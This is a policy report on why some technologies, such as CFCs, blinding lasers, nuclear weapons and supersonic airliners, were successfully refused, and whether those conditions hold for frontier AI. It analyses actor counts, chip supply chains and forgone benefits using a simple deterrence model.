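# Why some technologies were successfully refused, and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI

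## What a technological refusal is, and what makes one last

A technological refusal is a decision by those able to develop or use a technology to do without it because it is harmful or wrong, not because it doesn't work. In 1987 governments agreed to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer, and they later agreed to phase them out. In 1995 they banned laser weapons designed to blind soldiers permanently. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996, but no laboratory has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land for about half a century.

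Some people who want to stop or slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, cite these cases as precedents. Sceptics answer that nobody lost much by giving up blinding lasers, whereas frontier AI promises wealth and military power. Settling that dispute requires an explanation of why the earlier refusals lasted that is precise enough to apply to a new case.

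### Refusal, and what resembles it

A technology is refused when somebody could have built or used it but chose not to because of the harm or wrongness of doing so. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, uses a wider definition in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He defines restraint as indefinitely withholding from developing, or at least deploying, a technology, and his cases include projects that ended because of bureaucratic infighting. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a collection of cases by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower definition. It covers only actors who passed up substantial value out of concern for harm to others. This excludes an army that gives up gas because the wind may carry it back over its own trenches, which counts as a refusal in this report.

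A refusal counts as lasting once it has held for at least two decades with few violations. Requiring no violations would leave almost nothing to study. Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a survey of arms control from antiquity onwards, notes that even the bans on chemical and biological weapons have been violated, and treats success as a matter of degree. A lasting refusal may also be a mistake. Several countries have turned down nuclear power for decades. According to the post that became AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, this causes thousands of deaths a year in some cases, and the present nuclear safety regime is badly wrong.

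A pause, or moratorium, is a refusal meant to end on a set date or when a stated condition is met. In 1899, delegates at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Pacing means slowing development without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. American regulation of nuclear power resembles pacing. The state went on permitting reactors, but safety oversight made them about ten times as expensive to build, by AI Impacts' estimate. Builders learn to cut costs by building, so a rule that only slows construction can keep a technology expensive, and after some decades the result may be hard to tell from a refusal.

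Technologies go missing for other reasons too, and three of these are easy to confuse with refusal.

- Failure: the thing did not work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and ended it in the early 1990s, moving the money to applied computing. The agency had not judged thinking machines wrong. They had not arrived.
- Obsolescence: something better came along. A Church council banned the crossbow in the twelfth century, to no effect, and armies dropped it centuries later because firearms served them better.
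- Delay: nobody had got round to it. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a simple device for throwing thread across a loom, appeared in 1733. No one had turned it down in the meantime.

A workable test is to ask whether the people who stopped would have gone ahead if not for the harm. The answer is often unclear, as with nuclear-powered aircraft, which were abandoned because of both risk and cost. Maas argues that people usually overlook restraint because they remember the weapons that were built, forget those that weren't, and assume that a state would have raced to build any weapon that was any good. The opposite error is to count a poor investment as restraint. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* guards against this by keeping a separate list for cases such as the "AI winters", when funders lost interest in the field.

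The distinction matters for testing an old claim about technology. In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French philosopher Jacques Ellul argued that what he called technique, the whole body of rationally efficient methods, had come to advance by its own logic, largely beyond human choice. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, a Discover article by a member of the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, describes today's talk of unstoppable AI as the latest version of that view. A lasting refusal is evidence against the strong form of the claim, since people had an efficient method available and chose not to use it. The strength of that evidence depends on how useful the method was, because a ban on a useless weapon would be consistent with Ellul's argument.

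### What earlier writers found

Most of the systematic work comes from the law of war, where states have been trying to ban weapons for centuries and have left good records of the attempts. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Sean Watts (2015) reviewed these attempts, from poison to nuclear arms, and proposed six traits of the weapon itself that predict whether states will accept limits on it.

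Effectiveness is probably the most important factor. States rarely give up a weapon that can win a war or reach enemies nothing else can reach. Wide deployment also makes a weapon hard to ban, though the long campaign against landmines shows that this resistance can eventually be overcome. Medical compatibility is a less obvious factor. Weapons tend to survive if army surgeons know how to treat the wounds they cause, whereas states readily banned fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Those whose power a disruptive weapon threatens try to outlaw it, but they almost never succeed. Notoriety, meaning public revulsion, makes a ban easier. Novelty can help or hinder a ban. States accepted early limits on bombing from the air but resisted early limits on submarines.

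Rebecca Crootof (2015), also a law professor, asked the stricter question of what makes an outright ban both enacted and effective. Her eight traits are that the weapon causes needless suffering, that it strikes indiscriminately, that it is ineffective, that other means can achieve the same military end, that the ban is clear and narrow, that earlier rules covered similar weapons, that the public and campaigning groups care, and that enough of the relevant states commit to the ban. She does not give them equal weight. Campaigners accuse nearly every weapon of causing needless suffering, so that trait predicts little. But in most failed bans, the weapon was extremely effective and nothing else at the time could do what it did. Later that year, in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), she merged her list with Watts's into twelve conditions and added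 one that had been only implicit, that others can identify violations.

Scharre and Lamberth grouped these factors under two headings, desirability and feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects and the danger of upsetting the political order. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it and verify that others do, and how many states have to agree. This split explains outcomes that a single list of factors does not. States wanted to protect cities from bombing and merchant crews from submarines, but they failed because the rules allowed some uses and forbade others, and states stopped observing the distinction under the practical demands of war. The split also explains why states keep nuclear weapons even though they are far more horrible than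 chemical weapons. Nothing else does the same job as nuclear weapons, while most armies have done without gas.

They add two forces that fit under neither heading alone. One is path dependence, as when ancient prohibitions on poison made the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons easier. The other is fear of reprisal. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later article by Lamberth and Scharre, cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always brought violations by the other. Whether a rule had the legal force of a treaty seems to have made little difference.

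Maas also considers technologies that one country or institution dropped by itself, without a treaty. He identifies three features that seem to have helped: long development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable product along the way, control of the whole line of work by a single institution, and public aversion. The first is the most useful addition to the lawyers' lists because it concerns money. A project that earns nothing until it is finished can be cancelled in a budget meeting with little protest, while one that sells something every year has customers who would object.

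The three studies of weapons agree that states are most reluctant to give up militarily valuable weapons. Crootof quotes a 1928 verdict on the Hague conferences that a weapon's chance of being restricted varies more or less inversely with its effectiveness, and she finds that later practice partly supports this. Her main exception is chemical weapons, which have been effective in many situations but are under one of the strongest bans. The three studies also agree that revulsion helps but is not decisive. Decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons have not persuaded the states that own them to give them up. Maas lists causes of restraint ranging from infighting and political instability to treaty commitments and public pressure, but does not rank them. He judges the record of restraint to be better than rational interests alone would predict.

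The writers agree less about the rule itself. Scharre and Lamberth, like Crootof, put a lot of weight on whether a rule is clear and whether compliance can be checked. Neither is among Watts's six, because he was studying weapons rather than agreements. All the writers hedge. Watts concedes that politics, religion, timing and even personalities may outweigh anything about the technology, and Crootof finds it "tempting—and not inaccurate" to call every ban a one-off.

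### Six conditions

Put together and stripped of what is peculiar to war, these lists yield six conditions.

One condition is that there are few capable actors, meaning states, companies or groups that could build the technology within a few years if they chose to. This condition combines Scharre and Lamberth's count of necessary parties, Maas's single owner, and Crootof's point that a ban without the states that make the weapon is hardly a success.

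A refusal is more likely to last when the forgone benefit is small. The forgone benefit is what an actor gives up by refusing, after counting what it can still get by other means. This condition covers two of Watts's factors, effectiveness and deployment. Deployment matters because a technology already in use is harder to give up than one that exists only on paper. The absence of early profits also falls under this condition.

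Visible and attributable harm is the condition that differs most from the lists. Weapons lawyers could assume it, because a wound is easy to see and there is seldom much doubt about which army inflicted it. Outside war, harm may be slow, spread thin, or mixed with other causes. AI Impacts observes that opponents of nuclear power and of deliberately infecting vaccine volunteers still cite particular disasters decades later. This suggests that a traceable event can sustain opposition in a way that a statistic cannot, although the author is unsure how much such events cause opposition and how much they only illustrate it.

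An available substitute is another way to get most of the benefit without the feared harm. This condition comes directly from Crootof. A strong moral taboo is a shared rule that makes an act shameful whatever its benefits. This condition combines notoriety, horribleness and public aversion with the inherited force of older prohibitions. The last condition is a clear line, with a way for others to check that it is kept. It combines clarity with verification, which is how parties to an agreement make sure the others keep it. It also includes the ability to comply, because a rule that people break by accident doesn't give them a clear line to keep.

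This report leaves out some of the earlier criteria. Even in Watts's account, novelty could count for or against refusal. State commitment is closer to the outcome being explained than to a cause of it. Reprisal is covered below as a kind of penalty.

### A simple model

The conditions work on one another, and a small inequality makes it easier to see how. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers, and none of the writers above proposes it. An actor stays out of a technology when

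b − s ≤ d + t + qS

Here b is the actor's gain from building and s is what it can still get from a substitute if it does not build, so the left side is the benefit it gives up by refusing. On the right, d is the harm the actor expects to suffer itself, t is what it loses by breaking a taboo, q is the chance that others catch it, and S is the penalty if they do.

Five of the conditions appear in the formula. Forgone benefit is b − s, where s is the substitute. Visible and attributable harm raises d, because courts, customers and voters can hold a builder responsible only for harm they can trace to it. The builder can leave untraceable harm to strangers out of its calculation. Taboo is t. A clear line that others can check raises q. The inequality has to hold separately for each capable actor, so the number of actors is not a variable in it.

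Suppose using the technology brings the actor a benefit of b = 10 and a harm of d = 4, with no substitute and no taboo. The expected penalty qS then has to reach 6 to deter the actor. A penalty of 8 is enough if inspectors catch three cheats in four (q = 0.75), but it has to be 24 if they catch only one in four (q = 0.25). With a substitute worth 5 and a taboo that adds a loss of 2, the forgone benefit falls to 5, harm and taboo total 6, and the actor stays out without any enforcement.

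A heavier penalty can in principle make up for weak checking, but only up to what other states are prepared to inflict. If the heaviest penalty they would impose is 12, then in the bare case inspectors must catch at least half of all cheats. Below that rate, no credible threat is enough to deter cheating. This is a reason to look for substitutes before designing inspections, since each unit of s reduces the enforcement needed by one unit. Enforcement and taboo can also support each other. Lena Trabucco, a scholar at the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, contrasts the ban on expanding bullets, which is fragile because enforcement is weak, with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has both strong institutions and a taboo behind it.

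A refusal is harder to sustain over time than the single calculation suggests. In the comfortable case above, the margin is 1. If the technology improves until b = 12, the forgone benefit rises to 7 and the actor needs an additional reason to stay out. Something like this happened after 1899. States had been fairly willing to give up bombing from balloons, but became less willing once aeroplanes were developed. A lasting refusal has to survive every such change for twenty years or more.

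A refusal is also less likely to last when more actors are capable of breaking it. If each capable actor independently has a 95% chance of staying out for the whole period, the probability that all of them do is about 86% with three actors and about 21% with thirty. Real actors are not independent, which usually makes a refusal even less likely to last. One defection can raise the other actors' b, because a rival now has the technology, and lower their d.

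The effect on d depends on the kind of harm. AI Impacts notes that most past risks grew with the amount of a technology in use, so that two power stations are about twice as worrying as one, whereas some feared harms could come from a single system. In the second case, an actor that expects a rival to build anyway cannot avoid the harm by refusing, so d drops to zero. In the example with no substitute and no taboo, qS then has to reach 10 instead of 6, so at q = 0.25 the required penalty rises from 24 to 40.

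The model treats each government as a single decision-maker, which it is not. It also counts in b only the benefits an actor can capture for itself. Society may stand to gain enormously from a technology that no firm could profit from, and AI Impacts names this as the biggest doubt about its own cases. Finally, the model treats a taboo as a finite cost, but a taboo at full strength keeps actors from considering the option at all, so they never weigh its costs and benefits.

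### How the scoring works

Each condition is scored as met, partly met or not met. The criteria below are the same for the historical cases and for frontier AI. They come before any evidence about AI so that they cannot be adjusted to fit the conclusion.

| Condition | In the model | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable actors | How many times the inequality must hold | About ten or fewer could build it within a few years, and newcomers cannot join without their help | Few today but the number is growing; or many could, but all depend on an input that a few control | Many could build it, and no few control an input they need |
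| Small forgone benefit | b − s | Capable actors expect to lose little by abstaining | The loss is real but confined to one industry or one military use | Capable actors expect abstaining to cost them their security or a leading place in the economy |
| Visible, attributable harm | d | The harm has happened, or experts agree what it would be, and investigators can trace it to the technology and to its builder or user | People can see the harm but not trace it, or can trace only minor harms | The harm is a disputed forecast, or too diffuse to trace |
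| Available substitute | s | Something already on hand gives most of the benefit without the feared harm | A substitute covers some uses, or is unready or much dearer | Nothing else gives a sizeable share of the benefit |
| Strong moral taboo | t | Builders, their peers and rival countries all find the act shameful | The shame is strong in some countries or professions, or among the public but not the builders | Building it carries no shame, or brings prestige |
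| Clear, checkable line | q | Outsiders agree which side of the line an act falls on, and can detect a serious breach in time to respond | Only one of these holds | Neither holds |

The table has no row for the penalty S because S depends on what other states are willing to do, which is more a matter of politics than of the technology. S enters the analysis at the same point as checking. The rows for forgone benefit and substitute overlap by design. A good substitute improves both scores, but a technology of little value can meet the forgone-benefit condition without having a good substitute.

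The scores describe existing conditions, not those a future treaty might create. Where capable actors differ, the score is for the one with the most to gain from building, since a single defector can end a refusal. The thresholds are judgements, and another author might set the limit at eight actors or at fifteen. The six scores are not added into a total. Crootof declined to weight her traits, and in the inequality a good enough substitute or a strong enough taboo makes up for weakness elsewhere, so a refusal can last with three conditions met for one technology and fail with five met for another.

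## How many actors are able to build the technology

A technology is easier to refuse when few actors can build it, because fewer parties have to agree, each can watch the others, and a few suppliers of an essential input can withhold it from everyone else.

### Agreeing, watching and denying

If each actor has a 90% chance of keeping a refusal, instead of the earlier 95%, the probability that all of them keep it is 0.73 for three actors, 0.35 for ten and 0.04 for thirty. For an even chance that nobody breaks the refusal, each actor has to be about 79% reliable if there are three, 93% if there are ten and 98% if there are thirty. Promises and threats might make three governments 79% reliable. Over twenty years, though, several of thirty governments will change leaders or acquire a new enemy, and a 98% requirement leaves almost no room for that.

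Bargaining is also easier with fewer parties. Scharre and Lamberth argue that when a few states hold most of the military power, the success of arms control depends on getting those states to agree. They cite the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union concluded several successful arms control treaties, some of them bilateral, despite their open hostility.

As the number of actors grows, monitoring an agreement gets harder faster than reaching one. If every actor has to monitor every other, the work grows roughly with the square of their number. Three actors make three pairs, ten make 45 and thirty make 435. A small group also has fewer suspects, so if one of three rivals finds traces of a secret programme, it has only two others to investigate. Large groups can get around these problems by appointing a common inspector, but then they have to agree on what the inspector may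 see.

Denial can work even when many actors want to build the technology, but it requires a scarce input and a handful of suppliers who act together to withhold it. If the suppliers compete for customers, one of them will sell what another withholds.

Having few capable actors makes a refusal easier to arrange and police once they want one, but it does not lower the benefit that each gives up. Two rivals can race as hard as twenty. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads while negotiating limits on them.

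### Harms that add up, and harms that one builder can cause

A defection matters more when one builder can cause the harm, as with a pandemic from an engineered virus, than when the harm grows with use, as with the damage from CFCs.

The table applies the 90% figure to both kinds. It assumes that the builders are of equal size.

| Capable actors | Chance that all refuse | Harm that adds up: expected share of the full damage | Harm that one builder can cause: chance that it becomes possible |
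|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 10% | 27% |
| 10 | 35% | 10% | 65% |
| 30 | 4% | 10% | 96% |

If each actor who builds a technology adds a share of the total harm, a refusal by thirty actors that some of them break can still prevent nine-tenths of the damage, and the number of actors hardly matters. But if a single builder can cause the full harm, the same refusal achieves almost nothing. Nuclear weapons partly fit both cases, because each new possessor adds a chance of war or accident, and any one of them can destroy a city.

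Frontier AI poses both kinds of risk as well. Criminals use AI models for fraud and for breaking into computers, and that damage grows with the number of models and users. But it could take only one developer to lose control of a very capable system. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, starts from a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he concludes that careful developers should therefore be among the builders, partly because AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. If he is right about defence, one careless builder is less dangerous than the last column implies, and the case for an airtight refusal is weaker. If attack is easier than defence, the last column applies. Nobody has settled which is easier, and the answer may differ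 between computer security and biology.

Open-weight models complicate the count further. When a single developer publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone with enough hardware can use the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons provide the longest test of how the number of capable actors affects refusal. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that thirty-one countries at least explored a weapons programme, seventeen launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. So fourteen explored the idea without launching a programme, and seven launched one but stopped short of a deliverable weapon. Scholars code some of these episodes differently. Maas, in Verfassungsblog, puts the number of programmes undertaken or considered at about 31 to 38 and says that most were abandoned.

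Not all 21 cases count as refusals. Sweden dropped its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s after a long domestic debate, but a war and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's. Other governments stopped because an ally promised to protect them or pressured them. Calling every case moral restraint would overstate what happened, but many states that could have continued did not.

Control of nuclear material did much to limit how many states could build a bomb. The physics did not stay secret for long, but a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which don't occur naturally in usable form. Making either takes an industrial plant that is expensive and hard to hide. A state without such a plant had to build one itself or buy the parts abroad, and few countries sold them.

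In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. According to the history site Bunk, alarmed nuclear exporters drew up a "trigger list" of items that they would export only under safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. At the same time, the United States renewed its promises to defend allies in Europe and Asia that did without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. In the earlier inequality, the American guarantee was a substitute that raised s, while the export controls raised the cost of building.

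The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) turned this into a general bargain. States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and the nuclear-weapon states commit to pursuing disarmament under Article VI (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, 2026). Members also keep the right to civilian nuclear power. The treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties.

Some states built the weapons anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then withdrew. Pakistan got around the export controls in part through A. Q. Khan, an engineer who brought home centrifuge designs from his work in the Netherlands. Determined states could get around efforts to deny them the technology, but doing so delayed them. According to the dates in Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear*, five states tested weapons between 1945 and 1964, and only three more, India,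 Pakistan and North Korea, did so between then and 2006. Israel is widely thought to have had weapons since the 1960s without announcing a test, and South Africa built a small arsenal in the 1980s. No state has joined the list since 2006. Many people in the early Cold War expected nuclear weapons to become commonplace, and by that standard the limit on their spread is a considerable success.

None of the five states that had tested nuclear weapons by 1964 has given them up. South Africa, which had six weapons according to Barksdale, is the only state that built an arsenal and then destroyed it. Ukraine and Kazakhstan sent to Russia the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than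 a year earlier. Their institute, SIPRI (2026), finds that states are relying more on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power, reversing decades of effort to reduce them.

This failure strains the bargain for everyone else. The treaty's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed document in 2026, for the third time in a row. The immediate cause, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), was a dispute over Iran. The United States insisted on language that faulted Iran, while Iran objected to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. In the association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty* (2026), its experts also blame the five nuclear-armed treaty members for blocking meaningful new steps on disarmament. The association campaigns for disarmament,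 so its verdict on motives deserves some caution, but the warhead numbers are consistent with it.

Nuclear weapons partly meet the condition of few capable actors. More than ten countries are capable, counting those such as Japan and Germany that have the industry to build a bomb within a few years. Most others would need equipment or material that a few suppliers control. That was enough to keep the number of possessors at nine, but it gave them no reason to disarm. It arguably gave them a reason to keep their weapons, since a weapon is worth more when few others have it.

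### How many developers are at the AI frontier

To compare AI developers on a common scale, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its data from late May 2026, four American companies had a model scoring 155 or higher: OpenAI with GPT-5.5 Pro at 159, Google with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 157, Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.7 at 156 and Meta with Muse Spark at 155. A fifth American company, Elon Musk's xAI, had matched OpenAI's o3 model in July 2025.

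The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the four-point gap between OpenAI and Meta amounts to roughly three or four months of progress. This estimate is approximate because the uncertainty ranges of all four models overlap. Amodei, an industry insider, gives a similar figure in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

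An actor's lead is also the time it can hold back alone before a rival catches up. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026 to improve security and alignment, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial" given how close the competition was. Six weeks is between a third and a half of a three- or four-month lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He argues that this probably needs an international agreement, since the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. The number of years required is disputable, but even a two-year slowdown would outlast the lead.

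Governments, rather than companies, could be the parties to such an agreement. One American law could bind all five American developers, and the Chinese government could bind Chinese developers. Counting by government gives two actors at or near the frontier in 2026, as few as in the bilateral treaties of the Cold War. This is the most favourable count, and it depends on each government being willing to restrain its own companies.

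### How far behind China and the open models are

Estimates of China's lag behind the United States differ, mostly because some are in months and others in percentages. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to 14. The American standards agency NIST tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, according to Inc. Russia. Stanford University's AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% gap in October, down from about 9% in May, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

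The percentages are a poor guide to how many months separate the models. Bloomberg's figure comes from LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks on which DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Scores can't exceed 100, so strong models cluster near the top, and a few points can represent months of work. Only three of the top fifteen models on the same ranking were Chinese. Private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on, also tend to show a wider gap. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared trends on public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

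By late 2026 the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and that the lag may reach nine months. Some of that gap comes from a recent change in the index's method, which slightly hurt Chinese models. The lag is probably six to nine months, and the estimates that put the gap at a low single-digit percentage are outliers.

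The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is largely the lag of Chinese models. Epoch AI put it at four months on average in May 2026, or 8 ECI points, up from about three months in October 2025. Four months may be too short, because 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year, and Epoch itself compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Later figures collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are closer to these longer estimates. In October 2026 the top open-weight model in computer security, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

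Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, estimates that the gap has been three to seven months since the start of 2025, and gives a reason to doubt all such estimates. Testers run coding tasks with simple tools and a fixed budget, but developers train their models to work inside elaborate coding software. Nobody knows how much the gap would change if each model were tested in the setting its developer intended.

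### The chip supply chain

Far fewer companies operate one step up the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train frontier models. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced chips that Nvidia and its American competitors design. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. A few American "hyperscalers", such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own most very large data centres. Their capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A newcomer without access to these companies' products and services has to find substitutes for all of them.

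China is trying to make its own advanced AI chips but remains far behind. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin. The Huawei chip performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, against 35 to 50 quadrillion for Rubin, depending on the task. It has half the memory and about a fifth of the memory bandwidth. A Chinese developer would need about twenty Huawei chips to match the raw computing speed of one Nvidia chip. Those chips would also use more electricity and lose some performance when connected.

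American export controls already use this concentration, as the nuclear exporters did with their trigger list. Chinese developers got round earlier rules by renting computers in other Asian countries, and the US Department of Commerce has since tightened the rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) has pushed back its releases because it could get fewer advanced chips. The controls also push Chinese companies to replace what they cannot buy. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips, and Bloomberg's analyst doubts that the controls work because of DeepSeek's progress. Zhipu's delays and DeepSeek's progress are compatible if the controls delay China by some months now and give it a domestic supplier later.

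The exporters who withheld nuclear technology already had the bomb or were protected by an ally's, and they were keeping it from others. Similarly, the United States uses its control of chips to stay ahead of China, while Nvidia continues to sell to the American companies at the frontier. Control of the chip supply chain can limit the spread of the technology about as well as anything in the nuclear case. But it would support a refusal by the leaders only if the governments that hold it were prepared to use it against their own companies.

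### Two counts that move apart

The number of developers at the frontier is only part of the answer, because the compute needed to reach any given level of capability keeps falling. Epoch AI's data include estimates of training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run performs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 142 in February 2025. Three months later, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched that score with about an eighth of the compute. The gap is larger between xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, and Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released the following January. Kimi scored slightly higher with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute, but Epoch marks its Grok estimate as speculative, so the first comparison is more reliable.

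Some of the saving may come from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one and so avoids part of the cost of discovery. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies are widely believed to have advanced this way, though several of them deny it. If they have, followers depend on the leaders' models as well as the leaders' chips, and a halt at the frontier would slow them too, by an unknown amount.

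Falling costs increase the number of actors who can build a given system. Suppose, in an invented example, that a system costs $900 million to train this year and that the cost of matching it drops to a third each year. If five actors in the world can spend $900 million, fifteen can spend $300 million and fifty can spend $100 million, then five could build the system this year, fifteen next year and fifty the year after. If each independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all refuse falls from 59% to 21% and then to 0.5%. Meanwhile, a new frontier system might cost $2.7 billion, which perhaps only three or four actors can afford. The number of actors at the frontier can therefore stay level or shrink while the number able to match last year's frontier multiplies.

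With open weights, later arrivals don't need to train a model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. In a test that Epoch published in October 2026, GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Anyone who can download the model and pay that sum can attempt the same. Developers can still choose not to publish their weights, and some are doing so. Alibaba has kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed, and Google had published no successor to its open Gemma 4 models months after their release in April 2026.

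Once a frontier developer has built a system, others can match it within months, and an open version may follow in less than a year. A refusal to build a fixed capability therefore has to start before anyone reaches it. A refusal to go beyond the present frontier has to cover fewer actors. They include the five American developers, a handful of Chinese ones (the ones usually named are Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi), and anyone else who could assemble the chips within a few years.

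On that basis, frontier AI partly meets the condition. Few developers are at the frontier, and nearly all of them depend on chips from a supply chain with very few owners, but the number of developers could grow. Capabilities that already exist in open-weight models do not meet the condition at all. New systems would also score lower if Huawei or another maker could supply competitive chips in large numbers from outside the present supply chain.

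## How much is given up by refusing

The forgone benefit, b − s in the inequality, largely determines how hard rivals race. The deciding actor could often gain only a small part of what society would gain, and its potential gain can grow long after it has refused.

### Benefit to society and benefit to the decision-maker

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value their innovations created since 1948. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices and better products. If a technology would be worth $100 billion a year to society, a firm that kept 2% would gain $2 billion a year, and an expected loss of $3 billion a year from lawsuits or disgrace would be enough to stop it from developing the technology.

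A government captures more of the gain. American governments collect roughly a quarter of national output in taxes, so an extra $100 billion of output would bring them about $25 billion, and a loss of $3 billion would not deter them. A safety regulator may have little reason to want the same technology, because its budget stays the same whether the technology succeeds or not, but it takes the blame for an accident.

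### Supersonic airliners

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner, partly because Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde. Boeing won the design competition, and by 1969 airlines had reserved more than 120 delivery positions. The government was paying most of the development cost. In 1971 Congress ended the funding after a campaign over the expense, sonic booms, airport noise and possible damage to the ozone layer, and Boeing gave up the project. Two years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over American land.

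Harm and cost both counted in 1971, and they are hard to separate. But if the aircraft had promised large profits, Boeing could have sought private money, and it found none.

Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which gives some idea of what the United States gave up. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes but dropped nearly all of them. Only British Airways and Air France flew the aircraft, with 14 between them. Each plane carried about 100 passengers and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, which became a serious handicap when oil prices rose in 1973. The two governments never recovered the development cost. The Soviet rival, the Tu-144, made only 55 passenger flights.

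The overland ban caused some of this failure by closing routes such as New York to Los Angeles. With a large domestic market, manufacturers might have learned to build cheaper supersonic aircraft. Nobody can say how much cheaper, so the measured loss is a lower bound. But the American loss fell mostly on one industry, so this condition scores as partly met.

Fifty years later, the case for the ban had weakened. In January 2025 Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, flew a test aircraft faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. The aircraft flew high enough, and only slightly faster than sound, for the atmosphere to bend the shock wave back upwards. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the overland ban and replace it with a noise standard. Refusal now meant giving up more, because companies had aircraft to sell, and the harm that had justified the ban looked avoidable.

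### Anti-personnel mines

The 1997 Ottawa treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. More than 160 states joined, and members have destroyed over 50 million mines. Most gave up little, because few had a hostile army on the border. A study that the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned in 1996 also concluded that mines, even in very large numbers, usually had little or no effect on the outcome of a war.

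The states that expected to lose more stayed out, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas. The American government had asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, where mines help defend a heavily armed border, and refused to sign when the other negotiators would not grant it. The states that joined were therefore mainly those that gave up little by refusing mines. The treaty still did a great deal of good, because many of the worst-mined countries were poor states fighting civil wars.

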